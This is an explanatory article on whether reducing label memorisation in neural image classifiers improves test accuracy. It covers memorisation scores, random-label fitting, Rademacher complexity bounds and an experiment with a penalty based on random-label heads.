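# Does reducing sample memorisation improve a neural network's generalisation?

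## What does it mean for a network to memorise a training sample?

A neural network memorises a training sample when it learns that sample's answer by rote. For example, it has memorised a picture of a dog if it answers "dog" for that picture only because the picture, labelled "dog", was in its training data. Feldman and Zhang (2020) point out in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* that machine learning courses usually present memorisation as the opposite of generalisation, the ability to give right answers on new data. That view suggests that making a network memorise less will improve its generalisation, which experiments have supported in some settings and contradicted in others. Memorisation here means memorising labels. A language model's verbatim recall of text is a related but separate matter.

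### Training, testing and the gap between them

A classifier is a program that gives each input one label from a fixed list. Most experiments on memorisation use photographs as inputs. The standard collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 each have 50,000 small training photographs, in 10 and 100 classes respectively, and ImageNet has about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes. A neural network classifier contains adjustable numbers called parameters, often more of them than there are training photographs. Training changes the parameters step by step to bring the network's outputs closer to the labels in the training set. It starts from random parameter values and usually takes the photographs in random order, so two runs on the same data produce somewhat different networks.

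Training accuracy is the share of training samples that the finished network labels correctly. Test accuracy is the same share on a test set, a collection of samples from the same source that were not used in training. The generalisation gap is training accuracy minus test accuracy. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, use "generalization error" for this gap, while Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a survey of research on memorisation, use it for the error on unseen data. The difference matters because a method can shrink the gap without raising test accuracy. Users of a classifier care about test accuracy, so higher test accuracy is the sensible meaning of "better generalisation".

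A network overfits when it adapts to its training samples in ways that do not carry over to new ones. Typically, training accuracy keeps rising while test accuracy stalls or drops. A network interpolates when it fits every training label, including the wrong ones. Interpolation does not by itself imply memorisation. In *Exploring the Memorization-Generalization Continuum in Deep Learning*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) give the example of two classes that form well-separated clusters. A straight line between the clusters classifies every sample correctly, and a line fitted without any one of those samples would still classify that sample correctly.

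Regularisers are changes to training meant to keep a model from fitting its training data too closely. Common ones are data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images, such as random crops), weight decay (a penalty on large parameter values) and dropout (switching off random parts of a layer during training). They do not always prevent interpolation. When Zhang and colleagues trained Inception, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, it reached 100% training accuracy both with random crops and weight decay and with neither. Its test accuracy was 89.05% with them and 85.75% without them.

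### The memorisation score

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned the informal idea into a definition. Take a training set of n samples, where sample i is a picture xᵢ with a label yᵢ. Train many networks on the whole set and record how often they give xᵢ the label yᵢ. Then take sample i out, train many networks on the other n − 1 samples, and record the same thing. The memorisation score is the difference:

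mem(i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ] − Pr[h₋ᵢ(xᵢ) = yᵢ]

Here h is a network trained on all n samples, h₋ᵢ is one trained without sample i, and the probabilities are over the randomness of training. The first probability is the in-sample accuracy on sample i, and the second is the held-out accuracy on it. In practice the score lies between 0 and 1, because a negative score would mean that training on a sample made the network less accurate on it, which Feldman does not expect of most practical algorithms.

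Some invented figures show how the score behaves. Suppose three pictures in a training set carry the label "chair".

- An ordinary kitchen chair. Networks get it right whether or not they trained on it, so the score is about 1.00 − 0.99 = 0.01.
- The Iron Throne, a seat made of swords. Few other chairs look like it. Networks that trained on it answer "chair", and the rest mostly do not: 1.00 − 0.10 = 0.90.
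- A dog, labelled "chair" by mistake. Without the sample in training, networks answer "dog". With it, they fit the wrong label: 1.00 − 0.00 = 1.00.

The dog has a high memorisation score only if the network fits the wrong label. If a regulariser kept the network predicting "dog", its accuracy on the wrong label would be 0 with or without the sample in the training set, so the score would also be 0. Feldman writes this as an identity in which the error on a training sample equals its held-out error minus its memorisation score. When a network can't predict a label from the rest of the data, it must either memorise that label or get it wrong.

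The score does not distinguish the Iron Throne from the dog, although a good classifier should learn from one and ignore the other. Feldman and Zhang looked at real pictures across the range of scores and found clearly typical ones near 0 and a mixture of atypical, highly ambiguous and mislabelled ones near 1. Ambiguous pictures are common. For example, *What do larger image classifiers memorise?* (Lukasik, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2023) shows a CIFAR-100 picture that could reasonably be labelled either "forest" or "willow tree". Its label is "willow tree", but a 110-layer network gave "forest" a probability of 0.75 and "willow tree" 0.20.

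High memorisation scores are not rare. Feldman and Zhang estimated that 18,099 of the 50,000 training pictures in CIFAR-100 scored above 0.25. Computing the scores exactly would take millions of training runs, so they estimated them from thousands of networks, each trained on a random 70% of the data.

The score can miss memorisation of near-duplicates. If the training set holds two almost identical photographs of the Iron Throne, a network trained without one can still learn its label from the other, so both score low even if the network has memorised them. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*.

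### Fitting labels drawn at random

Another way to detect memorisation doesn't require retraining the network for each sample. Zhang and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with one of the ten labels picked at random, then trained networks as usual. Inception reached 100% training accuracy but only 9.78% test accuracy, about what guessing would give. On ImageNet, with more than a million random labels from 1,000 categories, training accuracy still reached 95.20% without any change to the training settings.

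A network can fit random labels only by rote learning. With true labels, it can learn what ships look like from thousands of pictures and then label a new ship correctly. But each random label is drawn uniformly from ten classes, independently of the picture and the other labels, so the other 49,999 samples contain no information about it. Whatever the training method, held-out accuracy is therefore 0.10 on average, by chance, and a network that fits all the random labels has an average memorisation score of 1.00 − 0.10 = 0.90.

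Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, trained 20 networks from different random starting points on the same random labels for CIFAR-10. The networks' predictions matched almost perfectly on the training images. On unseen images, the networks grew more confident during training but their predictions differed more, and test accuracy stayed near chance. Networks trained on true labels mostly made the same predictions on both sets of images. The number of passes over each image needed to fit the random labels fell as the training set grew, so a network that memorises does not simply store each label separately. Attri and Guth do not know why the number fell.

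Researchers can also give each sample a random label in addition to its real one. While the network learns its ordinary task, an extra output layer, called a random-label head, learns to predict the random labels. The share it gets right is the random-label accuracy. Becker and colleagues computed this accuracy and the memorisation score for the training pictures of CIFAR-100 and found a correlation of only 0.08. Noise does not explain the low correlation, since repeated estimates of a picture's random-label accuracy correlated with each other at about 0.9.

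The two measures may disagree on the kitchen chair. A network can recognise it as a chair without rote learning, so its leave-one-out score is near 0. But the network's internal representation of the picture may still hold enough detail for the extra layer to recognise this one photograph and attach an arbitrary label to it. Becker and colleagues conclude that the leave-one-out score measures generalisation from the rest of the training set to the one sample, and that random-label accuracy is the purer measure of memorisation. They have a point, because for a network that interpolates, the score is 1 minus the accuracy on that sample when it is held out. But random-label accuracy shows only that the network could tell a sample apart from the others, not whether it relied on this to get the real label right.

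### Why the average score equals the gap

The memorisation score has a property that random-label accuracy lacks: its average over the training set is, in expectation, the generalisation gap. The derivation is short. Average the in-sample accuracies of all n samples and the result is training accuracy. Now take the held-out accuracies. The network h₋ᵢ never trained on sample i, and sample i came from the same source as all the others, so trying h₋ᵢ on it amounts to a test on one fresh sample. Averaged over all samples and over the random draw of the training set, these one-sample tests give the test accuracy of a network that trains on n − 1 samples. So, in expectation:

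average score = training accuracy (n samples) − test accuracy (n − 1 samples)

Feldman says the effect of the one missing sample is typically less than 1/n, which is 0.002 percentage points for 50,000 pictures. Feldman's lemma uses errors, so its two terms appear in reverse order, and the average score is test error minus training error. The average must cover the whole training set to equal this gap. *Anatomy of a failure* (2026), a study of vision networks in scientific domains, averages the score into one number for a whole model but approximates it from the hardest 5% of samples, so that number does not equal the gap.

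A network with 100% training accuracy and 75% test accuracy thus has an average score of 0.25. Lukasik and colleagues found that in large networks most scores are close to 0 or 1, so such a network is better described as memorising about a quarter of its samples and inferring the labels of the rest than as memorising every label a little.

Suppose that some regulariser brings this network's average score down from 0.25 to 0.10. The gap is then 10 points. Test accuracy is training accuracy minus the average score, so it depends on how much training accuracy the regulariser cost:

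| | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100% | 75% | 0.25 |
| Small loss of fit | 90% | 80% | 0.10 |
| Medium loss of fit | 85% | 75% | 0.10 |
| Large loss of fit | 80% | 70% | 0.10 |

All three outcomes have the same fall in memorisation and the same smaller gap, but the network improves in one, performs as well as before in another and gets worse in the third. A fall in the average score reduces the gap arithmetically, so the smaller gap is not evidence that the network has improved. The same arithmetic does not apply to random-label accuracy, so a fall in it does not guarantee a smaller gap.

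The identity also explains why many older papers defined memorisation as the gap. Usynin and colleagues reject that definition, partly because an average doesn't show which samples a network memorised and because memorising some samples can raise accuracy on new ones.

### Observing memorisation and intervening on it

The numbers from real networks show how little can be learnt from watching memorisation and accuracy move together. Lukasik and colleagues trained ResNets, a common family of image classifiers, at several depths on CIFAR-100:

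| Layers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 66% | 57% | 9 |
| 20 | 90% | 67% | 23 |
| 44 | 100% | 71% | 29 |
| 110 | 100% | 73% | 27 |

From 8 to 44 layers, the networks with a larger gap, and so a higher average score, have better test accuracy. From 44 to 110 layers the relation reverses, because once training accuracy reaches 100%, test accuracy can rise only if the average score falls. Neither trend shows whether memorisation helps or hurts, since depth changed along with memorisation and affects accuracy in other ways.

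To test whether memorisation causes poor accuracy, one has to make the same network memorise less, keep everything else the same, and measure test accuracy again. Keeping everything else the same is difficult. In distillation, for example, a small network trains on a larger network's outputs instead of the raw labels, which tends to lower memorisation. With a 56-layer teacher, the 32-layer ResNet of Lukasik and colleagues went from 98% training and 69% test accuracy to 94% and 74%. With a 110-layer teacher, their 14-layer ResNet went from 82% and 65% to 68% and 58%. The gap between training and test accuracy shrank for both networks, but test accuracy rose by five points for the 32-layer network and fell by seven for the 14-layer one. Even the gain is hard to attribute to reduced memorisation, because the teacher's outputs also gave the small network information that the raw labels do not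 contain.

Deleting the memorised samples from the training set has the different side effect of leaving the network less data to learn from. Feldman and Zhang therefore compared the result with that of deleting the same number of samples at random. A penalty on memorisation during training comes closer to the ideal experiment. Becker and Risse (2024) questioned whether memorisation and generalisation have a direct causal link after trying such a penalty in *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric*. Their penalty lowered random-label accuracy but did not improve test accuracy.

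## What does classical learning theory predict if memorisation falls?

Becker and Risse had expected their penalty to raise test accuracy because of statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how well a rule fitted to a sample works on new data. The theory provides generalisation bounds, which are ceilings on test error that depend on training error and the model's complexity. One standard measure of complexity is how well the model can match random labels, which a network can do only by memorising. Less memorisation should therefore mean less complexity, a lower ceiling on test error and better accuracy on new data.

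### A guarantee for every function at once

A learning method's hypothesis class is the set of functions it could output. For a neural network of fixed design, each setting of the parameters gives one function from pictures to labels. The class contains all of these functions, and training picks one.

If a function is chosen without using the training data, its training error is a fair estimate of its test error. With 50,000 samples, the two will almost never differ by more than one percentage point. But training searches for a function with low training error, and some functions have low training error by luck. Suppose 1,024 people take a test of ten true-or-false questions in a language none of them can read, and each hands in a different set of answers. There are exactly 1,024 possible sets, so one person gets full marks, but that person will probably do no better than the others on the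 next test.

Uniform convergence is a guarantee against this kind of luck. A class has this property if, with high probability over the draw of the training set, training error and test error are close for every function in the class simultaneously. The guarantee then covers whichever function training produces, so there is no need to analyse the training procedure. The 1,024 answer sheets lack this property on ten questions, because one of them has a training error of 0 and a test error of about one half. How close the two errors are depends on how many different labellings the class can produce, so the theory needs a measure of that richness.

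### Rademacher complexity

Take m inputs and a class H of functions that label each input +1 or −1. Toss a fair coin for every input to get a random label σᵢ, which is also +1 or −1. The empirical Rademacher complexity of H on these inputs is

R̂(H) = E[ max over h in H of (1/m) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ]

The formula uses coin tosses σᵢ in place of the true labels. The product σᵢ h(xᵢ) is +1 when the function matches the coin toss and −1 when it does not, so its average over the inputs is the share of matches minus the share of misses, or twice the accuracy minus 1. The maximum is this average for the function that best matches a given set of coin tosses, and E averages that maximum over all possible sets. A complexity of 0.2 means that the best function in the class gets 60% of the random labels right on average.

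A class with a single function has complexity 0, because the function matches half of the coin tosses on average. A class that can produce all 2ᵐ labellings has complexity 1, because it always contains a function that matches every toss. Boyd-Graber's lecture slides, *Classification*, give both extremes.

A class that can memorise a limited number of labels lies between them. An example is the class of all functions that differ on at most k inputs from a rule chosen before seeing any data. On m = 50,000 inputs with random labels, the rule matches about 25,000 labels. The best function in the class uses its k exceptions to correct mismatches. Each correction turns a −1 into a +1 and adds 2/m to the average, so the complexity is about 2k/m when k is well below m/2. For k = 5,000, the complexity is 0.2 and the function matches about 30,000 labels, or 60%.

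For many classes, nobody can compute the complexity exactly, but a formula can bound it. Jakubovitz, Giryes and Rodrigues (2018) derive an upper bound for functions that output a weighted sum of the inputs in their survey, *Generalization Error in Deep Learning*. If the weight vector has length at most α and every input has length at most β, the complexity is at most αβ/√m, where m is the number of training samples. Halving α or quadrupling m halves the bound. Weight decay, a regulariser, keeps the weights small, so it reduces complexity directly in this setting.

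### The bound

The theorem for two labels appears in the lecture slides of Mohri, in *Learning with Infinite Hypothesis Sets*. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every function in the class satisfies

test error ≤ training error + R̂(H) + 3√(log(2/δ) / 2m)

The last term covers the chance that the training set is unrepresentative. For m = 50,000 and δ = 0.05, it is 3 × √(3.69 / 100,000), or about 0.018. For a training set the size of ImageNet, it is below 0.004. With this much data, whether the upper bound is useful depends on the complexity term.

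The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) divides the proof of a bound of this type into three parts. The proof concerns the worst gap, the largest amount by which test error exceeds training error for any function in the class.

- Concentration. Replacing one training sample changes the worst gap by at most 1/m. A quantity that depends so weakly on each of m independent samples rarely strays far from its average, so it is enough to bound the average.
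- Symmetrisation. Imagine a second set of m fresh samples and let the error on it stand in for test error. Sample i in one set and sample i in the other come from the same source, so swapping them makes no difference on average. Tossing a coin for each pair to decide whether to swap brings the random signs σᵢ into the formula.
- Reduction to Rademacher complexity. What remains is how well the functions' errors can line up with the coin tosses, counted once for each of the two sets. Errors take the values 0 and 1 instead of −1 and +1, which halves the measure, and the two halves add up to R̂(H).

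The factor 3 comes from applying a concentration inequality twice. One part accounts for how far the worst gap can deviate from its average. The other two account for the difference between the complexity measured on the given training inputs and its average over all possible training sets.

The class with exceptions shows how the terms trade off. Suppose that the fixed rule is wrong on 15% of pictures, and that the learner uses its exceptions to correct as many training errors as it can:

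| Exceptions allowed | Training error | Complexity | Ceiling on test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.168 |
| 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.188 |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.268 |
| 7,500 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.318 |

Each memorised label lowers training error by 1/m but raises complexity by 2/m, so it raises the upper bound on test error. The true test error is 0.15 in all four rows because new pictures are not on the list of exceptions.

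For other classes of functions, a richer class can lower the bound on test error if it reduces training error by more than it raises the complexity term. Princeton University's course notes *Toward Theoretical Understanding of Deep Learning* describe the usual advice as choosing a class complex enough to fit the data but simple enough to keep the gap between training and test error small. The notes add that deep learning does not seem to involve this trade-off, since more parameters lower both training and test loss.

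### From the bound to the expectation

Memorisation is usually seen as the opposite of generalisation. This view does not depend on any theorem, but the Rademacher complexity bound appears to make it precise. Becker and colleagues wrote that if training performance stays fixed, lower Rademacher complexity gives a better bound on test performance. Becker and Risse made the stronger claim that, according to classical theory, penalising random-label accuracy should improve generalisation itself.

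Getting from the bound to that expectation takes four assumptions:

1. Random-label accuracy is a good stand-in for Rademacher complexity. The formula needs the best function in the whole class for every set of random labels, and nobody can find it for a large network. Random-label accuracy comes from one trained network. The formula also has two labels, while Becker and colleagues use up to 100,000. In support, they show that dropout, weight decay and label smoothing (training towards slightly softened labels) all lower random-label accuracy.
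2. The penalty makes the hypothesis class smaller. The complexity term describes a set of functions, so it falls only if the penalty removes functions from the set that training chooses from.
3. Training error rises by less than complexity falls. If complexity drops from 0.20 to 0.10 and training error stays at 0.05, the ceiling drops from 0.268 to 0.168. If training error rises to 0.15 at the same time, the ceiling does not move.
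4. Test error follows the ceiling down.

### How complex are real networks?

The expectation also requires a complexity term small enough to matter. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues in effect estimated its size for image classifiers by training networks that fitted random labels. According to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective blog post, researchers already knew by then that the standard measures made networks look far too complex to generalise, but hoped to find another measure by which the functions that networks learn in practice are simple.

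Besides making every CIFAR-10 label random, Zhang and colleagues trained the same networks on other altered versions of the dataset. In one, they randomised only some of the labels. In others, they kept the original labels but shuffled the pixels the same way in every picture, shuffled them differently in each picture, or replaced the pictures with random noise of matching mean and variance. They kept the training settings the same throughout.

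The networks fitted every version. Training on random labels took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as training on true ones, by the blog post's reading of the results. Networks started to fit noise pictures sooner than real pictures with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise pictures differ more from one another than photographs of the same kind of object do, which makes arbitrary labels easier to attach. When only some of the labels were random, the networks still reached 100% training accuracy, but their test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, up to 90%, the error rate of guessing. The networks therefore still learned from the correct labels while they memorised the wrong ones.

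The result held for more than one network design. The table compares Inception with AlexNet, an older image classifier, and with two multilayer perceptrons, simple networks that do not use the layout of the picture. None of these runs used random crops.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, no regulariser | Test accuracy, weight decay | Training accuracy on random labels, no regulariser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
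| Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 86.03% | 100% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 77.36% | 99.82% |
| Perceptron, 3 hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 53.35% | 100% |
| Perceptron, 1 hidden layer | 1.21 million | 50.51% | 50.39% | 99.34% |

All four networks fit random labels almost perfectly, yet their test accuracy on true labels ranges from about 50% to 86%, so the ability to memorise does not explain the differences in accuracy.

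Weight decay stopped AlexNet from fitting random labels, while Inception and the perceptrons still fitted them. If weight decay helped by reducing the ability to memorise, AlexNet should have gained much more from it than the others. AlexNet gained 1.3 points of test accuracy, and the perceptron with three hidden layers gained 1.0. The table has one figure for each network and setting, so such a small difference is weak evidence either way.

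On ImageNet, regularisers mattered much more. Zhang and colleagues trained a larger Inception network with several combinations of them:

| Labels | Regularisers | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Augmentation, dropout, weight decay | 92.18% | 77.84% |
| True | Augmentation | 92.33% | 72.95% |
| True | Weight decay | 90.60% | 67.18% |
| True | None | 99.53% | 59.80% |
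| Random | Dropout, weight decay | 91.18% | 0.09% |
| Random | Weight decay | 87.81% | 0.12% |
| Random | None | 95.20% | 0.11% |

The full set of regularisers added 18 points of test accuracy, and data augmentation alone added 13. Without regularisers, the network still reached 59.80%, compared with 0.1% for guessing. Its test accuracy had peaked at 63.16% during training, so stopping early could have gained about three points, though that figure is somewhat optimistic because it uses test accuracy to pick the stopping point. Stopping early did not help on CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation may help but is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient" for controlling the generalisation gap.

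Weight decay alone cut the generalisation gap on true labels from 40 points to 23. The average memorisation score fell by about as much, because of its identity with the gap. But the network's capacity to memorise hardly changed, as it could still fit 88% of random labels, compared with 95% before.

From these experiments, Zhang and colleagues infer that the Rademacher complexity of such networks is about 1, its maximum. If a network can match any random labels, the best function in its class matches all the coin tosses, so the average in the formula is 1. Their tests had 10 or 1,000 classes instead of two, but they argue that the same observations hold for related two-class problems. For a network with no training errors, the bound on test error is then 0 + 1 + 0.018 = 1.018. Test error can never exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative.

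They also proved that a network needs few parameters to be this flexible. A two-layer network with 2n + d weights can produce any labelling of n samples, where d is the number of values in each input. Their CIFAR-10 pictures had 28 × 28 pixels in three colours, so d = 2,352 and 102,352 weights are enough for all 50,000 pictures. The smallest network in their experiments had about twelve times as many. The result also makes bounds based on the VC dimension uninformative. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. *Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (2019) gives an upper bound on Rademacher complexity of a constant times √(VC dimension / n), and the square root is at least 1 once the class can label all n samples in every way.

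One remedy is to consider only functions with small weights, as in the formula αβ/√m. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a method that predicts from a picture's similarity to each training picture. The method fitted every training label and had a test error of 1.2%, which adding a regulariser did not improve. Preprocessing the pictures halved the test error but increased the size of the weights from about 220 to 390, so in this example the solution with larger weights generalised better.

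### What changed in the 2021 version

The same five researchers republished the work as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021), with the same experiments but more careful wording of several claims. In the original introduction, they wrote that the results rule out VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability (a limit on how much a trained model can change when one training sample changes) as explanations of why networks generalise. In the new introduction, they wrote that the results rule out "several standard generalization bounds".

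Researchers can test a proposed measure of generalisation by computing it for a network trained on true labels and for one trained on random labels. If the two values are the same, the measure cannot explain why only the first network generalises. Rademacher complexity fails this test because its formula does not depend on the true labels.

The later version also defines "effective capacity", which the first version did not define precisely, as the size of the set of models that a training procedure can reach. This set can be much smaller than the full hypothesis class. The random-label runs are evidence about the smaller set, because ordinary training found the functions that fitted the random labels.

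The restatement also changed the formula, applying Rademacher complexity to the network's losses instead of its outputs. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, describes this as the typical way to derive a bound. For a loss that counts errors, Mohri's slides show that the complexity of the losses is half that of the outputs, so its maximum is ½ instead of 1. The bound for losses multiplies complexity by 2, so the complexity term still adds at most 1.

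A new section surveys the research that followed. Some theorists had derived tighter generalisation bounds, including some for methods that output a probability distribution over networks instead of a single network. Others had studied how training favours some functions over others even without an explicit regulariser. The paper concludes that when a model's capacity greatly exceeds the size of its training set, fitting every training label, including wrong ones, does not necessarily conflict with generalisation.

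## Does penalising memorisation during training raise test accuracy?

In a 2024 workshop paper, Becker and Risse used random-label heads to measure a network's memorisation while it learned real classes, and to reduce that memorisation through a penalty. The penalty did not improve test accuracy in their main experiment. Accuracy rose in some other settings, but they attribute those gains to side effects of the penalty.

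### Earlier measurements with random labels

Other researchers had already used the idea behind Rademacher complexity in experiments. Zhu, Rogers and Gibson, in *Human Rademacher Complexity*, estimated how well a person can fit random labels, using a procedure they call "learning the noise". Rong, Khant and colleagues, in *The Label Recorder Method*, applied the idea to standard classifiers that are not neural networks. They took 300 pictures of the handwritten digits 0 and 1, shuffled the labels, trained a model on them and tested it on the same 300 pictures. The label recording score is the model's accuracy, averaged over 500 repetitions. Guessing scores 0.50. Logistic regression, a simple linear method, scored 0.66. A decision tree scored 0.79 with a maximum depth of 6 and 1.00 with a maximum depth of 16.

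The score translates into a number of samples. If a model memorises m of d samples and guesses the rest from ℓ equally likely labels, its expected accuracy is

accuracy = m/d + (1 − m/d) × 1/ℓ

By this formula, logistic regression performs like a model that memorises about 96 of the 300 digits. The formula also helps to interpret accuracy on random labels. With ten classes, an accuracy of 10% means no memorisation, and a network that memorised half of its training set would get 55%.

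A label recording score measures how much a model can memorise when there is nothing else to learn. It does not show how much the model memorises while learning real classes, and the method cannot reduce that amount.

### How the heads and the penalty work

Becker and Risse keep each picture's random label the same throughout training and treat the network as two parts. The feature extractor, which is all the layers before the last, turns a picture into a list of numbers called features. The classification head, which is the last layer, turns the features into a probability for each class.

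The method adds one random-label head per class next to the classification head, each with one output per random label. For CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, using ten random labels adds 1,000 outputs. If a picture shows a willow tree and its random label is 7, the right answer is output 7 of the willow-tree head.

Training lowers a loss, a number that is high when the outputs are far from the desired ones. Three losses are used here. In the formulas, y is the picture's class, s is its random label, and n is the number of random labels. The classification head gives class y the probability p(y), and the random-label head for class y gives random label i the probability q(y, i).

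- The class loss is −log p(y). It trains the feature extractor and the classification head, as in any ordinary classifier.
- The random-label loss is −log q(y, s). It trains only the random-label heads.
- The penalty is −(1/n) Σᵢ log q(y, i). It trains only the feature extractor, after multiplication by an adjustable strength λ. It is lowest when the head for the correct class gives every random label the same probability, 1/n.

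When λ is 0, the heads only measure memorisation and don't affect the rest of the network. When λ is above 0, the heads detect traces of individual pictures in the features, while the penalty changes the feature extractor to remove those traces.

The design resembles one from fairness research. Alvi, Zisserman and Nellåker (2018), in *Turning a Blind Eye*, trained a network to estimate people's ages from photographs of film actors, in which the women tended to be younger than the men. To stop it using gender as a clue to age, they trained a second classifier to predict gender from the features, then changed the features until its predictions were uniform. These two steps work in opposite directions, so Alvi and colleagues alternated between them. Becker and Risse instead restrict each loss to its own part of the network. A random label, unlike gender, also corresponds to nothing visible in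 the picture.

### Why reversing the random-label loss fails

A simpler penalty would be the random-label loss with its sign reversed, which rewards the feature extractor when the heads get a random label wrong. According to Becker and Risse, this makes training unstable because the easiest way to lower such a loss is to learn nothing.

A calculation with invented probabilities shows the problem. Becker and Risse also obtain class predictions from the random-label heads by adding up the probabilities within each head, which makes sense only if all 1,000 outputs together sum to 1. Features that reveal nothing about a picture then give every output a probability of 0.001. Features that reveal only the class give 0.1 to each of the ten outputs of the correct head. Suppose features that also identify the picture give 0.91 to the right random label and 0.01 to each of the other nine outputs of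 that head.

| What the features reveal | Random-label loss | Reversed random-label loss | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6.91 | −6.91 | 6.91 |
| The class | 2.30 | −2.30 | 2.30 |
| The class and the individual picture | 0.09 | −0.09 | 4.15 |

Of these three cases, the reversed loss is lowest for features that reveal nothing, so minimising it works directly against the class loss. The penalty is lowest for features that reveal only the class, which is what the experiment needs.

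The calculation also shows why each class has its own head. With a single head of ten outputs, features that contain no information would produce uniform predictions, so they would get as low a penalty as features that reveal the class.

### What the experiment found

Becker and Risse trained a WideResNet-16-4, a 16-layer ResNet with wider layers than usual, on CIFAR-100 for 200 passes over the data, with ten random labels and no other regulariser. Without other regularisers, the network had plenty of room to overfit, so a penalty on memorisation had a good chance of helping.

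Becker and Risse first ran the heads with λ at 0. Random-label accuracy came close to 100%, although the random labels had no influence on the feature extractor and each head is a single layer. The features of a network that learns only the real classes are therefore detailed enough to distinguish nearly all the pictures within a class. Training and test accuracy levelled off quickly, while random-label accuracy kept rising even after training accuracy had nearly reached 100%. Becker and Risse suggest that this could be a sign of growing overfitting, though any such overfitting did not show in test accuracy.

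The heads might do some of the memorising, since each has to sort only 500 pictures into ten groups. In their 2026 follow-up, Becker and colleagues trained a head on the features of an untrained network, but the head failed to learn the random labels. That check used a different network, a different dataset and a single head, so it does not rule out memorisation by the 100 heads used here.

Dropout, weight decay and label smoothing each lowered random-label accuracy, as in the follow-up, but this need not be how they improve test accuracy.

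Becker and Risse also attached the heads at different depths of VGG16, an older network with 13 convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, followed by three ordinary layers. Each head got its own copy of every layer from the chosen point onwards. With two random labels, 50% accuracy meant no memorisation. Accuracy rose steeply once the copies included between five and seven layers, counted from the output, and so reached well into the convolutional part. Making the copied layers wider did not significantly raise accuracy in a test with three copied layers, although larger heads can fit more labels. How much memorisation a head detects therefore depends on where it is attached.

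Finally, Becker and Risse trained with the penalty. It lowered random-label accuracy, most clearly in the runs without weight decay, but did not improve test accuracy. They conclude that this contradicts what they had expected from Rademacher-based bounds.

### The penalty also acts like a higher learning rate

The learning rate sets how far the parameters move at each training step. Becker and Risse noticed that raising λ had much the same effect on test accuracy as raising the learning rate, and the formula for the penalty explains why. Let P be the total probability that the random-label heads give to the correct class, and let r(i) be the share of P that goes to random label i. Since q(y, i) = P × r(i), the penalty splits into two terms:

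penalty = −log P − (1/n) Σᵢ log r(i)

The term with r(i) removes information about individual pictures. But −log P is another class loss, computed from the random-label heads instead of the classification head. Because of it, the loss in the table is 6.91 for features that reveal nothing and 2.30 for features that reveal the class. Raising λ therefore trains the feature extractor harder on the real classes, in addition to any effect on memorisation.

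The extra class loss is strong enough to replace the ordinary one. In another experiment, Becker and Risse removed the class loss and the classification head, trained the feature extractor with the penalty alone and took class predictions from the random-label heads. It still learned to classify. With data augmentation, its test accuracy was slightly higher than that of ordinary training, but in several other settings, such as training without augmentation, it was significantly lower.

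To separate the two effects, they tried many combinations of λ and learning rate. Raising λ significantly improved test accuracy at low learning rates but lowered it at learning rates above 0.5. Someone who tested the penalty only at a low learning rate might credit the clear gain to reduced memorisation, when a higher learning rate would have had a similar effect.

Changes in training settings can raise test accuracy by a few points. In an experiment from *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026), a small image classifier reached 100% training accuracy on CIFAR-10 at seven combinations of learning rate and batch size (the number of pictures used in each training step), but its test accuracy ranged from 83.27% to 85.52%. A penalty that changes the effective learning rate could produce a difference of that size without any specific effect on memorisation.

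At the best learning rate, the memorisation penalty raised the test accuracy of Becker and Risse's network when they flipped, cropped and blanked out parts of the training images, but not when they trained without augmentation. Tuning the learning rate therefore explains some but not all of the gains.

### The penalty also acts like label smoothing

Ordinary training pushes the network to give the correct class a probability of 1. Label smoothing lowers that target to 1 − δ and divides δ equally among the other classes. With δ = 0.3 and 100 classes, the correct class has a target of 0.7 and each of the others about 0.003. For N classes, Becker and Risse rewrite the smoothed loss as

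loss = −(1 − δ − δ/(N − 1)) log p(y) − δ/(N − 1) Σᵢ log p(i)

The first term is the class loss multiplied by a constant, about 0.697 in this example, which amounts to a change in learning rate. The second term pushes the predictions towards equal probabilities for all classes. The memorisation penalty also combines a class loss with a push towards uniform predictions, but those predictions are over random labels.

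Label smoothing also changes the features that the random-label heads receive. Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019) plotted these features for three image classifiers in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* The training images of each class formed a much tighter cluster with smoothing than without it, because the smoothed loss pulls every image of a class towards the same point. Images that lie close together are harder to tell apart, which would explain why smoothing lowers random-label accuracy.

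In *Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck*, Kudo (2025) found a similar loss of irrelevant detail. Kudo trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures partly covered by randomly chosen handwritten digits, then trained new classifiers to read the digit from the networks' features. The digit has nothing to do with the picture's class, so it resembles a random label. Label smoothing removed much of the information about the digit.

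Becker and Risse combined different amounts of label smoothing with different strengths of the penalty, this time with 100 random labels. Label smoothing alone raised test accuracy by more than 4 points at its best setting, δ = 0.3. The penalty alone gave a smaller but still significant gain. With smoothing fixed at δ = 0.3, accuracy fell steadily as the penalty grew stronger. When the penalty was very strong, the amount of smoothing made no significant difference.

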